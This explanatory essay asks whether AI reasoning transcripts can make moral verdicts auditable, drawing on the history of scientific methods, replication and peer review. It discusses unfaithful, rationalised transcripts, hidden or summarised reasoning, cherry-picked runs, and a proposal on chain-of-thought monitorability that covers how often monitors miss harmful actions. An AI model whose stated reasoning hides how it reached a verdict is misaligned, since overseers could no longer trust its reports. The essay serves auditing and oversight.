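# AI reasoning transcripts as auditable records of how moral conclusions were reached

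## The question: accepting moral conclusions that an AI system reached

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The text before the answer is the model's reasoning transcript, or chain of thought. On a moral question, the transcript usually looks like an argument, with considerations for and against, some weighing, and finally a verdict, the moral conclusion the model states.

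Scientists publish their methods so that strangers can inspect, contest and rerun the work. Transcripts might let strangers do the same with an AI system's moral verdicts. That depends on what kind of text a transcript is, who can see it, and how it is connected to the verdict that follows. This now matters in practice because serious people propose giving AI a large role in settling moral questions, and some would also let it make the decisions.

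### How a reasoning model gets from a question to a verdict

A language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is in a text. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An ordinary chatbot starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first generates written working (the transcript), which can run from a few lines to many pages, then a marker that ends the working, and then the answer. The model computes the answer from all the text before it, including the transcript, so the transcript can affect the verdict. Because the software usually picks tokens partly by chance, asking the same question twice can produce different transcripts and occasionally different verdicts.

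The transcript, though, is only an output of the model's computation. The model carries out billions of arithmetic operations to produce each token, and none of them appear in the text. Those operations could fix the verdict before the model writes its reasons. How often this happens is an empirical question with its own literature.

Developers teach models to reason at length mostly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes transcripts like those that ended in correct answers more likely. James Tillman, writing in November 2026 for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thought that long transcripts trained this way had probably sped up AI progress in general. The basic method scores only the answer, not whether the transcript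 accurately describes how the model reached it. A question such as how much the living owe to people not yet born has no answer key to score against.

Models have become good at moral argument. The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks that current systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". He recalls in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that until about mid-2022 the idea that any AI system had even a little of this competence was fanciful. He separates the ability to recognise and understand moral reasons from the disposition to act on them, and most of his group's work so far concerns the ability. He also doesn't assume that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers that a competent model would match, so his judgement about the quality of models' reasoning leaves open whether their verdicts are true.

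### Why anyone would accept a moral conclusion they did not work out

People rely every day on conclusions they didn't work out themselves, such as drug doses or the load a bridge can take, but many are less comfortable doing this with right and wrong. Moral deference is accepting a moral claim because a trusted source makes it, without understanding the reasons for it. Two lines of thought suggest that people may often face the question of moral deference with AI.

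One argument starts from how badly earlier generations erred. In interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, the philosopher William MacAskill gave the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious and still defended slavery. The present generation is probably making equally large mistakes without noticing. MacAskill proposes that humanity first bring the risk of extinction close to zero, then spend a very long time in what he calls the long reflection, working out what is of value before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. He suggested that perhaps 10 billion people might debate these questions for 10,000 years, a short time compared with the billions of years humanity may have. Toby Ord's strategy for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020) also places the long reflection after humanity has made itself safe from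 existential catastrophe.

The other line of thought is about time. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* that AI that speeds up research could pack a century of technological progress into a few years. Hard-to-reverse decisions would then arrive in rapid succession, and nobody would have 10,000 years to reflect on them. But the same AI systems could also do much of the reflecting, at their own speed.

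In the earlier interviews, MacAskill said that telling very capable systems to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" because it would close off options. He preferred that AI systems do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences for people to learn from, while people continue to judge what is right. As a fallback, he allowed for handing decisions to AI gradually, over a very long period. His preferred arrangement depends on people being able to read, follow and test the systems' arguments.

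### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay published by Forethought in June 2026, went much further. It argued that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, whom Forethought hosted as a visiting scholar. The essay gives three reasons. First, developers can build virtue into AI on purpose, whereas evolution did not select for it. Second, greater intelligence helps with the hard factual questions that good decisions depend on. Third, some decisions may have to be made faster than any human can manage.

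These reasons rest on a claim about how bad a moral mistake could be. The essay's example comes from population ethics, the study of how to value possible future populations. Totalism ranks populations by their total welfare, while critical-level theories count an extra life as good only if its welfare passes some threshold. The best world according to a critical-level theory might have only about 1% of the possible value if totalism is right, and the totalist's best world might be worse than nothing if the critical-level theory is right. Philosophers have not settled which view is correct. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that humans deciding for themselves would probably lose nearly all of the value at stake, and that reflective AI has better odds.

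Under the proposal, the hand-off should happen only once people have strong evidence that the systems are not scheming. By then, the systems should also have shown real aptitude for philosophy, stable preferences, enough intelligence for the decisions in question and a willingness to keep revising their values. They should have a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company. Ideally, a legal process would let humans take control back.

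The essay proposes that people find out whether a particular verdict is right by asking the AI, once benchmarks and surveys of professional philosophers have given some assurance that it is good at philosophy. A sequel, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, proposes that philosophers grade AI systems for philosophical competence and in this way produce systems better at philosophy than any current person. People would trust the AI because it had done well on these assessments, and would not need to inspect the reasoning behind each conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog argues against giving them a veto, which would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

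The comparison with chess assumes what is in dispute. A beginner who cannot follow Carlsen's moves can still see that he wins, but moral reasoning produces no such clear result for an observer to check. Philosophers' ratings are a partial substitute, but philosophers disagree about the very questions the AI would be used to settle. Running a company well is mainly evidence of a system's competence in business.

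Bentham's Bulldog also expects that people would not listen. People give little weight to expert testimony on non-empirical matters, and if a superintelligent system told them that the suffering of wild animals was a grave problem, most would probably be unmoved. They also correct the errors they least mind correcting, so the errors left for AI to point out will tend to be the ones they are most attached to. The essay treats this as a reason not to leave the decision to humans. It is at least as good a reason to ask what would entitle people to believe such a verdict. It is not unreasonable to doubt an unwelcome and surprising moral claim from a source one cannot check, and the obvious thing to show a doubter is the reasoning.

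Critics have attacked the idea on other grounds. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objected that it is hard to see what democracy would mean once an AI sets the direction of civilisation, or at what point most of humanity would have agreed to this. She also doubted that anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent. A trustworthy transcript might ease that doubt, but it would do much less to answer the objection about consent, since a person can be persuaded that a decision is correct and still object to having had no part in it. The essay defending the idea argues that the quality of decisions is what matters and that voters already hand power to representatives. But voters can remove representatives, so much depends on having a legal way to reverse the handover, which the essay lists only as an ideal.

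By the autumn the argument had reached the AI companies. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans in directing society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry believe this because it seems inevitable to them, whether or not they think it good. Ball published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), presenting it as his own opinion and not OpenAI's.

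On November 25 Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and his statement that people would want to stay in charge in many cases. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay" with a handover of society. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

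Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it fair to infer from Amodei's writings that he supported a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considered the denial consistent with Amodei's public record, but complained that the companies had no stable plan to offer instead. The only alternative he knew of that was less bad than a handover was not to build superintelligent AI.

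Amodei's distinction does not settle the middle case, in which an AI system argues for a moral conclusion and people decide whether to act on it. None of the executives' remarks that Mills and Castro quoted would rule out this arrangement, and it is close to what MacAskill recommended. It also matters to supporters of a hand-off, who need reasons to trust AI moral reasoning beforehand.

### A worked example, and what an auditor would need

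The following case is invented; no model produced it. Suppose that new technology brings the minerals and energy of the asteroid belt within reach, and an international body asks a reasoning model how to divide them. The model's verdict is that a tenth must be held for later generations. Boiled down, the transcript runs:

1. People who live later count equally with people who live now.
2. A reserve would probably reach them.
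3. People now would lose little by it.
4. When a large benefit can be had at small cost, one ought to give it.
5. So hold a tenth of the newly reachable resources for later generations.

The first and fourth steps are moral claims, and the second and third are predictions. A delegate defers to the model if she votes for the reserve because the model is known to be wise, but not if she votes for it because she has thought the steps through and finds them convincing.

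Suppose a third delegate wants an audit, in which people or systems other than the author examine the record and can reject the conclusion. The record must first be available and complete. If the company that runs the model releases only a shortened version that omits the third step, nobody outside can object that a tenth is a heavy loss for poor countries. The five lines support holding something back, but they do not justify a tenth rather than a twentieth, so the full text should also include that calculation.

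The record must also be faithful, meaning that the reasons it states are the ones that produced the verdict. Perhaps the body's question hinted that its chairman favoured a reserve, the hint fixed the verdict, and the five steps are a rationalisation, composed to support a conclusion already settled. One test is to look for load-bearing steps, those whose removal or alteration changes the model's conclusion. An auditor could rewrite the second step to say that the reserve would almost certainly be looted within a century, then have the model continue from there. The argument depends on that step, so if the model still arrives at a tenth, its verdict did not depend on the argument as written.

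The record also has to be legible, meaning that a human reader can follow it. The five lines above are legible, but a real transcript might run to hundreds of pages or rest on concepts that no delegate has met before. Legibility is separate from faithfulness, since a rationalisation can also be easy to follow.

Finally, someone must be able to check the claims. Economists can test the third step against data. The second is a forecast over centuries, and the best available evidence is how long past reserves and trusts have lasted. Logicians can check whether the fifth follows from the other four. There is no way to measure whether the first and fourth are true, and people can still disagree about them after every factual question has been answered.

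The sections below take these four requirements in turn, after a look at how published methods earn trust in science.

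## What published methods do for trust in science

Most people who believe an experimental result did not see the experiment. Robert Boyle, who studied the properties of air in England around 1660, needed a way to convince people who had not seen his experiments. Modern scientific papers still use much of what he worked out.

### Boyle's reports for absent readers

Boyle's main instrument was an air pump, which Robert Hooke largely built for him in 1659. A piston drew the air out of a glass vessel of about 30 quarts, and Boyle recorded what happened to the things inside, such as a barometer or a mouse. The pump was expensive, hard to operate and prone to leaks. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, could trace only about seven such pumps anywhere in the decade after the invention.

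Everybody else had to rely on testimony, and Boyle thought one person's testimony too weak to establish a fact. He compared it to testimony in a murder trial, where one witness was not enough to convict but two ordinarily were. *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of Shapin and Simon Schaffer's *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), treats Boyle's facts as both social and intellectual products, because an experience became a fact only when many people could share it.

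So Boyle tried to increase the number of witnesses to his experiments. He performed them in front of others, named his most distinguished spectators in print, and published instructions so that other people could repeat the work. Shapin thinks it mattered most that Boyle wrote reports detailed enough for readers to picture the scene and judge it as if they had been present. Shapin calls this virtual witnessing.

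Boyle's engraving showed the particular pump he owned, with shading, rather than a diagram of pumps in general. He reported leaks and failed trials, partly to reassure beginners whose own trials went wrong and partly to show that he was not hiding inconvenient results. He left "a conspicuous interval" on the page between his observations and his explanations of them, so that a reader could accept the observations and reject the explanations. He wrote confidently about what he observed but filled his remarks on causes with "perhaps" and "it seems".

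Boyle used his methods to support claims about what had happened inside the glass, and did not expect them to make people agree about why air is springy. A moral verdict is more like the explanation than the observation, so even a perfect equivalent of Boyle's report would support only part of what a moral transcript contains.

Few other people repeated Boyle's air-pump experiments. Seven years after the first trials, he had heard of only one or two other working pumps, and of one or two new experiments by their owners. By the mid-1670s he thought that probably nobody, himself included, would ever repeat many of the experiments, so he was adding still more detail to his reports, which had become a substitute for repetition.

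This substitute had an obvious weakness, since a liar can also write vividly. Boyle's readers had other reasons to believe him. They knew he was an earl's son, which Shapin argues made his modest manner more persuasive, and they gave more weight to Oxford professors as witnesses than to Oxfordshire peasants. A language model can easily produce circumstantial detail, whether or not what it describes happened.

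### Critics, repetition and penalties

An author's honesty therefore has to depend on something besides the report. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) attributed it to the institution of science. He saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists have better characters than other people. He argued that they behave well because fellow experts can verify their results, which subjects them to "rigorous policing". Scientists get recognition only for what they publish, and publishing exposes the work to rivals. Merton used the term "organised scepticism" for the shared practice of suspending judgement and examining beliefs by empirical and logical criteria, including beliefs that others hold sacred.

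Merton was probably too optimistic in thinking that false claims had little effect in science. But he recognized that the public has less protection from them, because lay people often cannot tell real scientific authority from an imitation, and experts are more likely to abuse their position when they answer to the public instead of qualified peers. A company that released its model's moral arguments to the public without review by competent critics would be in the same position as those experts.

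Not all criticism helps. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, starts from the point that data never determine a theory on their own. The data may be correlations, for example, while the hypothesis is about causes, and scientists bridge the gap with background assumptions. People rarely notice an assumption that everyone around them shares. Longino, a philosopher of science, therefore wants critics with different points of view, and she sets four conditions for their criticism to be effective:

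- The community has recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
- Its beliefs change over time in response to criticism. Tolerating dissenters is not enough.
- Critics and authors can appeal to public standards, which are themselves open to criticism.
- Intellectual authority is equal, in the sense that agreement does not come from political or economic power or from shutting out relevant perspectives. Longino does not require that untrained people count equally on every matter.

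Publishing a transcript would not by itself satisfy any of these conditions. Suppose that delegates from poor countries showed that setting aside a tenth of the asteroid belt's resources would harm them seriously. On Longino's account, their objection must be able to change the verdict, and it must not matter that the company running the model is richer than they are. The condition about standards is the hardest to apply to moral reasoning. Moral philosophers share some standards, such as consistency and attention to counterexamples, but they have nothing that counts against a view as plainly as a failed prediction does in science.

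Knowing that others might repeat their experiments also makes authors more careful, although scientists seldom do this. Hardwig (1985) observed in *Epistemic Dependence* that they repeat an experiment only when it is important and something about it seems "fishy". An author who makes a surprising and important claim can expect someone to try to repeat the work.

Finally, scientists can face consequences for being wrong. Journals can retract papers, which *The Peer Review Process* (2024) describes as a fallible incentive to good practice, and scientists who commit fraud can lose their careers. Because a model has no career, any penalty would have to fall on the company that runs it, or consist of no longer using the model for moral questions.

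### Believing without checking

These arrangements matter most to people who never take part in them. The philosopher Hardwig opened his paper with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer. He argued that such beliefs can be rational. If an expert has done the necessary inquiry, a layperson can have good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons, even without being able to follow them. The layperson's evidence is about the expert and does not strengthen the case for the claim itself. Someone who refused to believe anything this way would end up with cruder and less reliable opinions.

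Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The experiment belonged to a series that cost perhaps $10 million. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data. The team then split into five groups, which took measurements on 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or the community, rather than any one person, knows them.

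The historian of science Naomi Oreskes argues in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) that trust in science should rest on the community's vetting of claims. On this view, published methods help people who never read them. A patient who takes a drug can suppose that qualified people were able to examine the trial, and that a serious objection would have become public. That inference is more reliable if those people examined the trial thoroughly.

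Hardwig's defence of deferring to physicists does not automatically cover deferring to an AI system that argues well about ethics. He accepted that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is protecting colleagues. Such suspicions count for less among peers, who can test the argument directly, but they would be reasonable grounds for doubting a model whose developer stood to gain from a particular verdict. Hardwig also thought laypeople should suspend belief, if they can, when the best experts disagree, and the best philosophers often disagree on moral questions. He restricted his argument to propositions for which there is evidence, and in earlier work he had analysed moral reasoning as a dialogue among presumed equals.

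### The paper as a record of thought

Scientific papers earn this trust although they are poor records of how scientists think. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the immunologist Medawar (1964) argued that they are fraudulent in the sense that they give a false account of the thinking that led to the work, not that they misstate the facts. In the standard biology paper, scientists present their results as if the results had poured into an empty mind, then pretend in the discussion to wonder whether they mean anything. According to Medawar, real research begins with an expectation, which may be little more than an inspired guess, and this determines which experiments seem worth doing and which observations seem relevant. He wanted scientists to put the discussion first and admit where they had started, but his only comment on the methods section was "that is OK".

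Medawar held that having an idea and testing it are "totally separate acts of mind". The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had made a similar distinction in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) between the context of discovery, which is how somebody comes to think of a claim, and the context of justification, which is the case for accepting it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but other chemists can ignore the dream and test the idea by running the reaction.

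The misleading story about how researchers reached a claim does little damage because readers can test the claim without knowing what the researchers were thinking. Readers do need an accurate methods section, which describes what the researchers did to their cells or mice, so that they can repeat the procedure and dispute it.

A transcript looks much more like a diary than a published methods section. If it misdescribes how the model reached its verdict, critics can still test the model's predictions against data, as they could with the forecast about the asteroid reserve. But they can judge the model's moral premises only by the argument for them, and philosophers disagree about whether a good argument is enough when its origin is suspect.

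The history of a result sometimes matters in science. A team might try twenty analyses and report only the one that worked. The published method would be accurate, and anyone with the data could run it and get the same answer, but readers who knew about the other nineteen would give the result much less weight. Similarly, a company could put a moral question to its model a hundred times and publish only the transcript it liked best. Even if every line faithfully described how the model reached its verdict that time, the transcript would still mislead the public.

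### How well the checking works

From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tested published methods by setting out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012. Errington, Denis and colleagues describe the project in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. The team dropped about half of the experiments during the design stage. It submitted plans for the other 97, from 32 of the papers, to a journal for peer review, and began laboratory work only on experiments whose plans the journal had accepted.

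| Stage | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Chosen for repetition | 193 |
| Described fully enough in the paper to design a protocol from it alone | 0 |
| Covered by a plan that the team submitted for peer review | 97 |
| Covered by a plan that the journal accepted | 87 |
| Started | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

The missing details were mostly mundane, such as catalogue numbers for reagents, the number of cells to inject into a mouse, and the exact days on which to take measurements. The team wrote to the original authors for help. For 41% of the experiments the authors were very or extremely helpful, but for 32% they were no help at all or did not reply. The reply to one request for specifics was that "a standard procedure was used". Even with expert-reviewed protocols, 51 of the 76 experiments the team started needed changes along the way, and the team could make all the necessary changes in only 21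 of those.

The fall from 193 to 50 left the other 143 findings untested, not disproved. Costs and delays ended some of the attempts. The companion paper, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, reports the results of the completed experiments. Among effects originally reported as positive, the median effect was 85% smaller in the replications. The team also applied five pass-or-fail measures to 112 effects, positive and null, and 51 of them (46%) passed at least three. A failure could mean that the original finding was a fluke, or that it held only under some unidentified condition.

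One of the replications shows why a dated record of the reasoning is useful. The team planned to test a drug on cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, but could not get all the cell lines used in the original study. Reviewers of the plan raised no concern about substitutes. When the results failed to match the original, reviewers attributed this to the different cell lines and asked the team to label the outcome "inconclusive", but the team declined. The reviewers may have been right about the cells, but they raised the objection only after seeing the results. Without the earlier reviews, nobody could have told this possible rationalisation from a concern the reviewers had held all along.

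The project also shows how much readers of a written method depend on being able to question its author. Errington and colleagues filled many of the gaps by asking people who remembered the work or had kept notes. If an auditor asks a model what it meant by a step in an old transcript, the model generates new text. It can reread the transcript, but it has no separate memory of the computation.

Peer review, in which experts read a paper before a journal accepts it, catches less than many outsiders suppose. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second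 and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers between papers had little effect. *The Peer Review Process* recounts a 1998 test in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper and no reviewer found more than five.

Reviewers can still reach the right decision without finding most of the faults. In the trial's first report, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), 76% of untrained reviewers recommended rejection, as did 84% and 92% of reviewers in the two trained groups. But authors and later readers can't learn about unnoticed errors from a recommendation to reject.

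Adding reviewers helps less than it would if they spotted errors independently. Three independent reviewers, each with a 30% chance of spotting any given error, would together find about two thirds of the errors (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66). But reviewers tend to notice the same errors and are likely to miss the same ones. In all three of the *BMJ* papers, the error they caught most often was biased randomisation, a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments. Reviewers also seldom have the data or the computer code, as noted in *(Errors in statistical tests)3* (2008), so they cannot check the most important parts of an analysis.

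### What a substitute would have to do

Science can tolerate incomplete descriptions of methods and inattentive reviewers partly because people go on to use its results. When the drug companies Bayer and Amgen tried to build on promising published findings in cancer biology and related fields, Bayer could confirm only 25% of the findings it checked and Amgen only 11%. The mistakes showed up when a drug target did not behave as described, so the companies did not have to spot them in the papers. An unsound moral verdict might never be exposed this way. The international body could set aside the wrong share of the asteroid belt without any visible failure. Moral verdicts would then have to rely more on the earlier checks than scientific results do, and those checks already miss many mistakes in science.

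Whatever takes the place of published methods for AI moral verdicts would need to:

1. fix a detailed record, including abandoned and unfavourable attempts, that nobody can quietly alter afterwards;
2. put that record in front of people whom the author did not choose;
3. give them something to do besides read, such as rerunning a step, changing it, or testing a premise against data;
4. attract critics who are competent to object and who gain by finding a mistake;
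5. make the author answer them, and revise or withdraw the verdict when they are right;
6. impose a cost for errors on someone who could have prevented them;
7. let people who will never read the record find out who has checked it, and what they found.

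## What is recorded and who can see it

An auditor would need more than the transcript. In the asteroid example, somebody worded the question, a company chose the model and its settings, and the model may have searched the web or exchanged messages with other models before it answered. Any of these could have changed the verdict.

### What a complete record holds

A complete record of an AI moral inquiry would have nine parts.

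| Part of the record | What an auditor cannot find out without it |
|---|---|
| The question, word for word | Whether the wording favoured an answer, for instance by mentioning what the chairman wanted |
| System instructions, which the company or its customer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight | Whether somebody told the model which moral view to take |
| Exact model version | Which system to test, since two versions sold under one name can disagree |
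| Settings, such as how long the model may reason and how random its choice of tokens is | How to repeat the run under the same conditions |
| Raw transcript, the text exactly as the model generated it | Which arguments and calculations the model tried and dropped |
| Tool calls, such as web searches, and their results | Whether a factual premise came from a good source |
| Messages between agents, if several AI systems shared the work | Which of them introduced a premise, and whether another objected |
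| Discarded runs | Whether the published verdict is typical |
| Final answer, as generated | Whether anyone edited it before release |

Reasoning settings are easy to overlook, but they can change a model's verdict. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, with reasoning switched on and with it off or at its minimum. Switching it on changed a model's usual verdict on between 1% and 9% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With reasoning on, at the settings Madur used, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated an average of 33 tokens of reasoning per question and Qwen3.5 generated 2,639. The study is also a decent example of record-keeping, because Madur listed the exact versions and settings, released 2,963 responses from 3,000 attempts, and accounted for the 37 missing ones.

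Messages between agents matter more as companies sell teams of models as a single product. *Reasoning*, a developer guide from Grok's maker, SpaceXSI, describes a version of Grok in which 4 or 16 agents collaborate on a request. With 16 agents, an auditor who saw only the text of the agent that wrote the answer could miss the work of the other 15.

### Who can read the raw transcript

Outside programs usually reach a model through an API, an interface that takes in a question and returns an answer. In late 2026, most of the large American AI companies return at most a summary of the model's reasoning through their APIs. Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe this policy, and OpenAI tells developers that it does not expose raw reasoning tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek returns the reasoning text itself, according to its document *Thinking Mode*.

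| Company | Readable reasoning | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Summary, only on request for newer models | Yes |
| OpenAI | Summary, only on request | Yes |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 and 3) | Summary, only on request and sometimes empty | Yes |
| SpaceXSI (Grok 4.7) | Summary | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Raw transcript | Not needed |

Access to Claude's reasoning has narrowed over time. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full transcript, while the Claude 4 models returned summaries. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, users get no readable reasoning unless they ask for a summary. Several recent Claude models may also refuse requests to include their internal reasoning in the answer.

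The companies have given several reasons for not showing full transcripts. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. OpenAI describes some of its restrictions as safeguards against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output. When Gemini 2.5 was current, Google said in the forum thread *Massive Regression* that very few users of its app would ever read the full text. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, consider distillation a legitimate concern, along with the fact that transcripts sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

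These reasons are weaker for moral questions. An argument about asteroid reserves is unlikely to include instructions for making a weapon, and a competitor could learn little from a handful of transcripts. A company could therefore keep its general policy and still publish the raw transcripts of a few important moral inquiries.

Auditors can read all the reasoning of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. OpenAI's gpt-oss is one such model, and a developer noted in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* that it gives full access to its reasoning text. An auditor who runs an open-weight model can also keep the settings constant and save a copy that no company can withdraw. To test whether the conclusion depends on the claim that a reserve will last, the auditor can change that step and have the model continue from there. Outsiders cannot do this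 with Claude, because Anthropic requires users to send reasoning back unmodified and does not let them write the start of an answer for its current models.

### What a summary can hide

Suppose the model first calculated that a twentieth of the asteroid belt's resources was enough, noticed that the figure depended on a guess about population, made a different guess, and got a tenth. A summary might read "considered several shares and settled on a tenth", which is accurate but omits the guess on which the conclusion depends. Summaries can also drop a "perhaps", making a tentative argument sound certain.

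At Anthropic, a different model summarises the reasoning. The reasoning model never receives the summary, so it cannot correct mistakes in it. Anthropic withholds some passages for safety and returns them only in encrypted form. Several recent Claude models also write progress updates, notes meant for the person watching the work. When a user asks for summaries, these notes look the same as summarised reasoning, so a reader cannot tell which text the model wrote for an audience.

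Summaries also make a transcript look easier to understand than it is. Davies and Bearman describe a better practice in an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents. The report printed "plain-language interpretations" alongside the original text, so readers could see how far the two differed.

Users can at least find out how much a summary leaves out, because companies charge for the full reasoning and report its length. A 150-word summary of 20,000 tokens, or roughly 15,000 English words, is about 1% as long as the original. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, argues that a company that shows only summaries decides whether outside auditors can evaluate its model once it is in use. This is true for audits that examine how a step was worded or changed, but a summary may be enough for someone who only wants to know which considerations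 came up.

### How an outsider could know that a transcript is genuine

Even a full transcript is a text file that anybody could have written or edited. The basic protection is to log every run automatically as it happens. But if the company keeps the log, outsiders also need to know that nobody has changed it since.

A company can use a cryptographic hash to show that a transcript has not changed since a given date. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and if the function is sound, nobody has a practical way to construct another text that matches. The company could publish the string on the day of the run without revealing the transcript. If it released the transcript a year later, anyone could compute the hash again and compare. A match would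 show that this exact text existed on the day the company published the string, but not that a model had generated it.

Some companies already authenticate transcripts for their own purposes. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, and when a user sends it back, the API checks that Claude generated it. On recent models, the API also checks the preceding conversation and can reject the request if the user has altered an earlier message. OpenAI has a similar check, which removes reasoning if the user has edited what came before it. Both checks link the reasoning to the question that led to it, which an auditor would want to establish. But only the company can read the encrypted text. An international body could keep the encrypted copy and require the company by contract to decrypt it for an auditor.

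If a model's weights are open, an auditor can check a transcript for tampering by feeding it in after the question and seeing how likely the model was to generate each token. A sentence inserted by a person would probably contain some very unlikely tokens. A careful forger could have the model write the insertion under different instructions, which would be much harder to detect.

An auditor who reruns a model may not get the same text, even after removing the deliberate randomness by always taking the most probable token, a setting known as temperature zero. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds 0.4 again, because it rounds each sum down to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The chips that run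 language models add long lists of numbers, in an order that can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests they are handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the two texts may have little in common after that.

Madur ran three of the five models at temperature zero and still saw some variation. Across all models and settings, three repeat runs gave different verdicts on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The ethical theory the model named as the basis for its verdict varied more often, on 4 to 22 scenarios.

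People who use a model through a company's API often can't control its temperature, the setting for how random its output is. Anthropic rejects requests that change the temperature on its current models, and DeepSeek's API ignores the setting when reasoning is on. An auditor's failure to reproduce a transcript word for word is therefore not evidence of forgery.

### Publishing one run out of many

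Someone who can run a question many times and publish only one transcript can usually get the verdict they want, even if it is rare. Suppose a model asked about the asteroid belt recommends no reserve at all in 2% of runs, and a mining company wants that verdict. If the runs are independent, the chance that 200 runs never produce it is 0.98²⁰⁰, or just under 2%. The company therefore has about a 98% chance of getting at least one transcript it likes, and on average it would get four. With only 35 runs, its chance would still be slightly better than half.

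An auditor with access to the same model and instructions could find out that the published verdict was unusual by rerunning the question. If the model gave the no-reserve verdict half the time, the chance of seeing it at most once in 20 reruns would be about 1 in 50,000. If the model gave it 2% of the time, the chance would be 94%. So 20 reruns are usually enough to tell a typical verdict from a rare one.

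Reruns don't reveal whether the mining company also tried several wordings or models and chose the combination that suited it. In Madur's study, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others on 21 of the 100 scenarios when reasoning was off or at its minimum, so anyone free to choose among those models could have obtained either verdict on those 21.

Medicine has long had a similar problem with unreported trials. A drug that does nothing will look effective in some trials by luck, and a manufacturer that published only those would mislead doctors without falsifying any data. Since 2005, to publish a trial in leading medical journals, researchers have been required to register it publicly before enrolling the first patient. Anyone can then see which registered trials never reported results. Researchers who also register the outcome they intend to measure cannot quietly replace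 it with one that turned out better.

Before an AI moral inquiry, a company could register the question, the instructions, the model version, the settings, the number of runs and the rule for combining their verdicts. It could then publish a hash of every run, so that outsiders could count the ones it had not released. Registration would protect less here than in medicine, because a medical trial needs patients and hospitals and is hard to hide. A company can try 200 runs in private in an afternoon and then register the wording that produced the verdict it wanted. Having an outside body write the question and run the model would be safer.

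### Disclosure and accountability

Davies and Bearman's proposal of November 2026 asks developers to disclose five things regularly:

- raw transcripts, for qualified third parties, with enough detail about the model's design to show whether it can do complex reasoning without writing it down;
- a score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow the transcripts;
- results from a set of tests of faithfulness;
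- the share of harmful actions that the developer's monitoring system misses;
- how much better a monitor does when it can read the transcript than when it sees only the model's actions.

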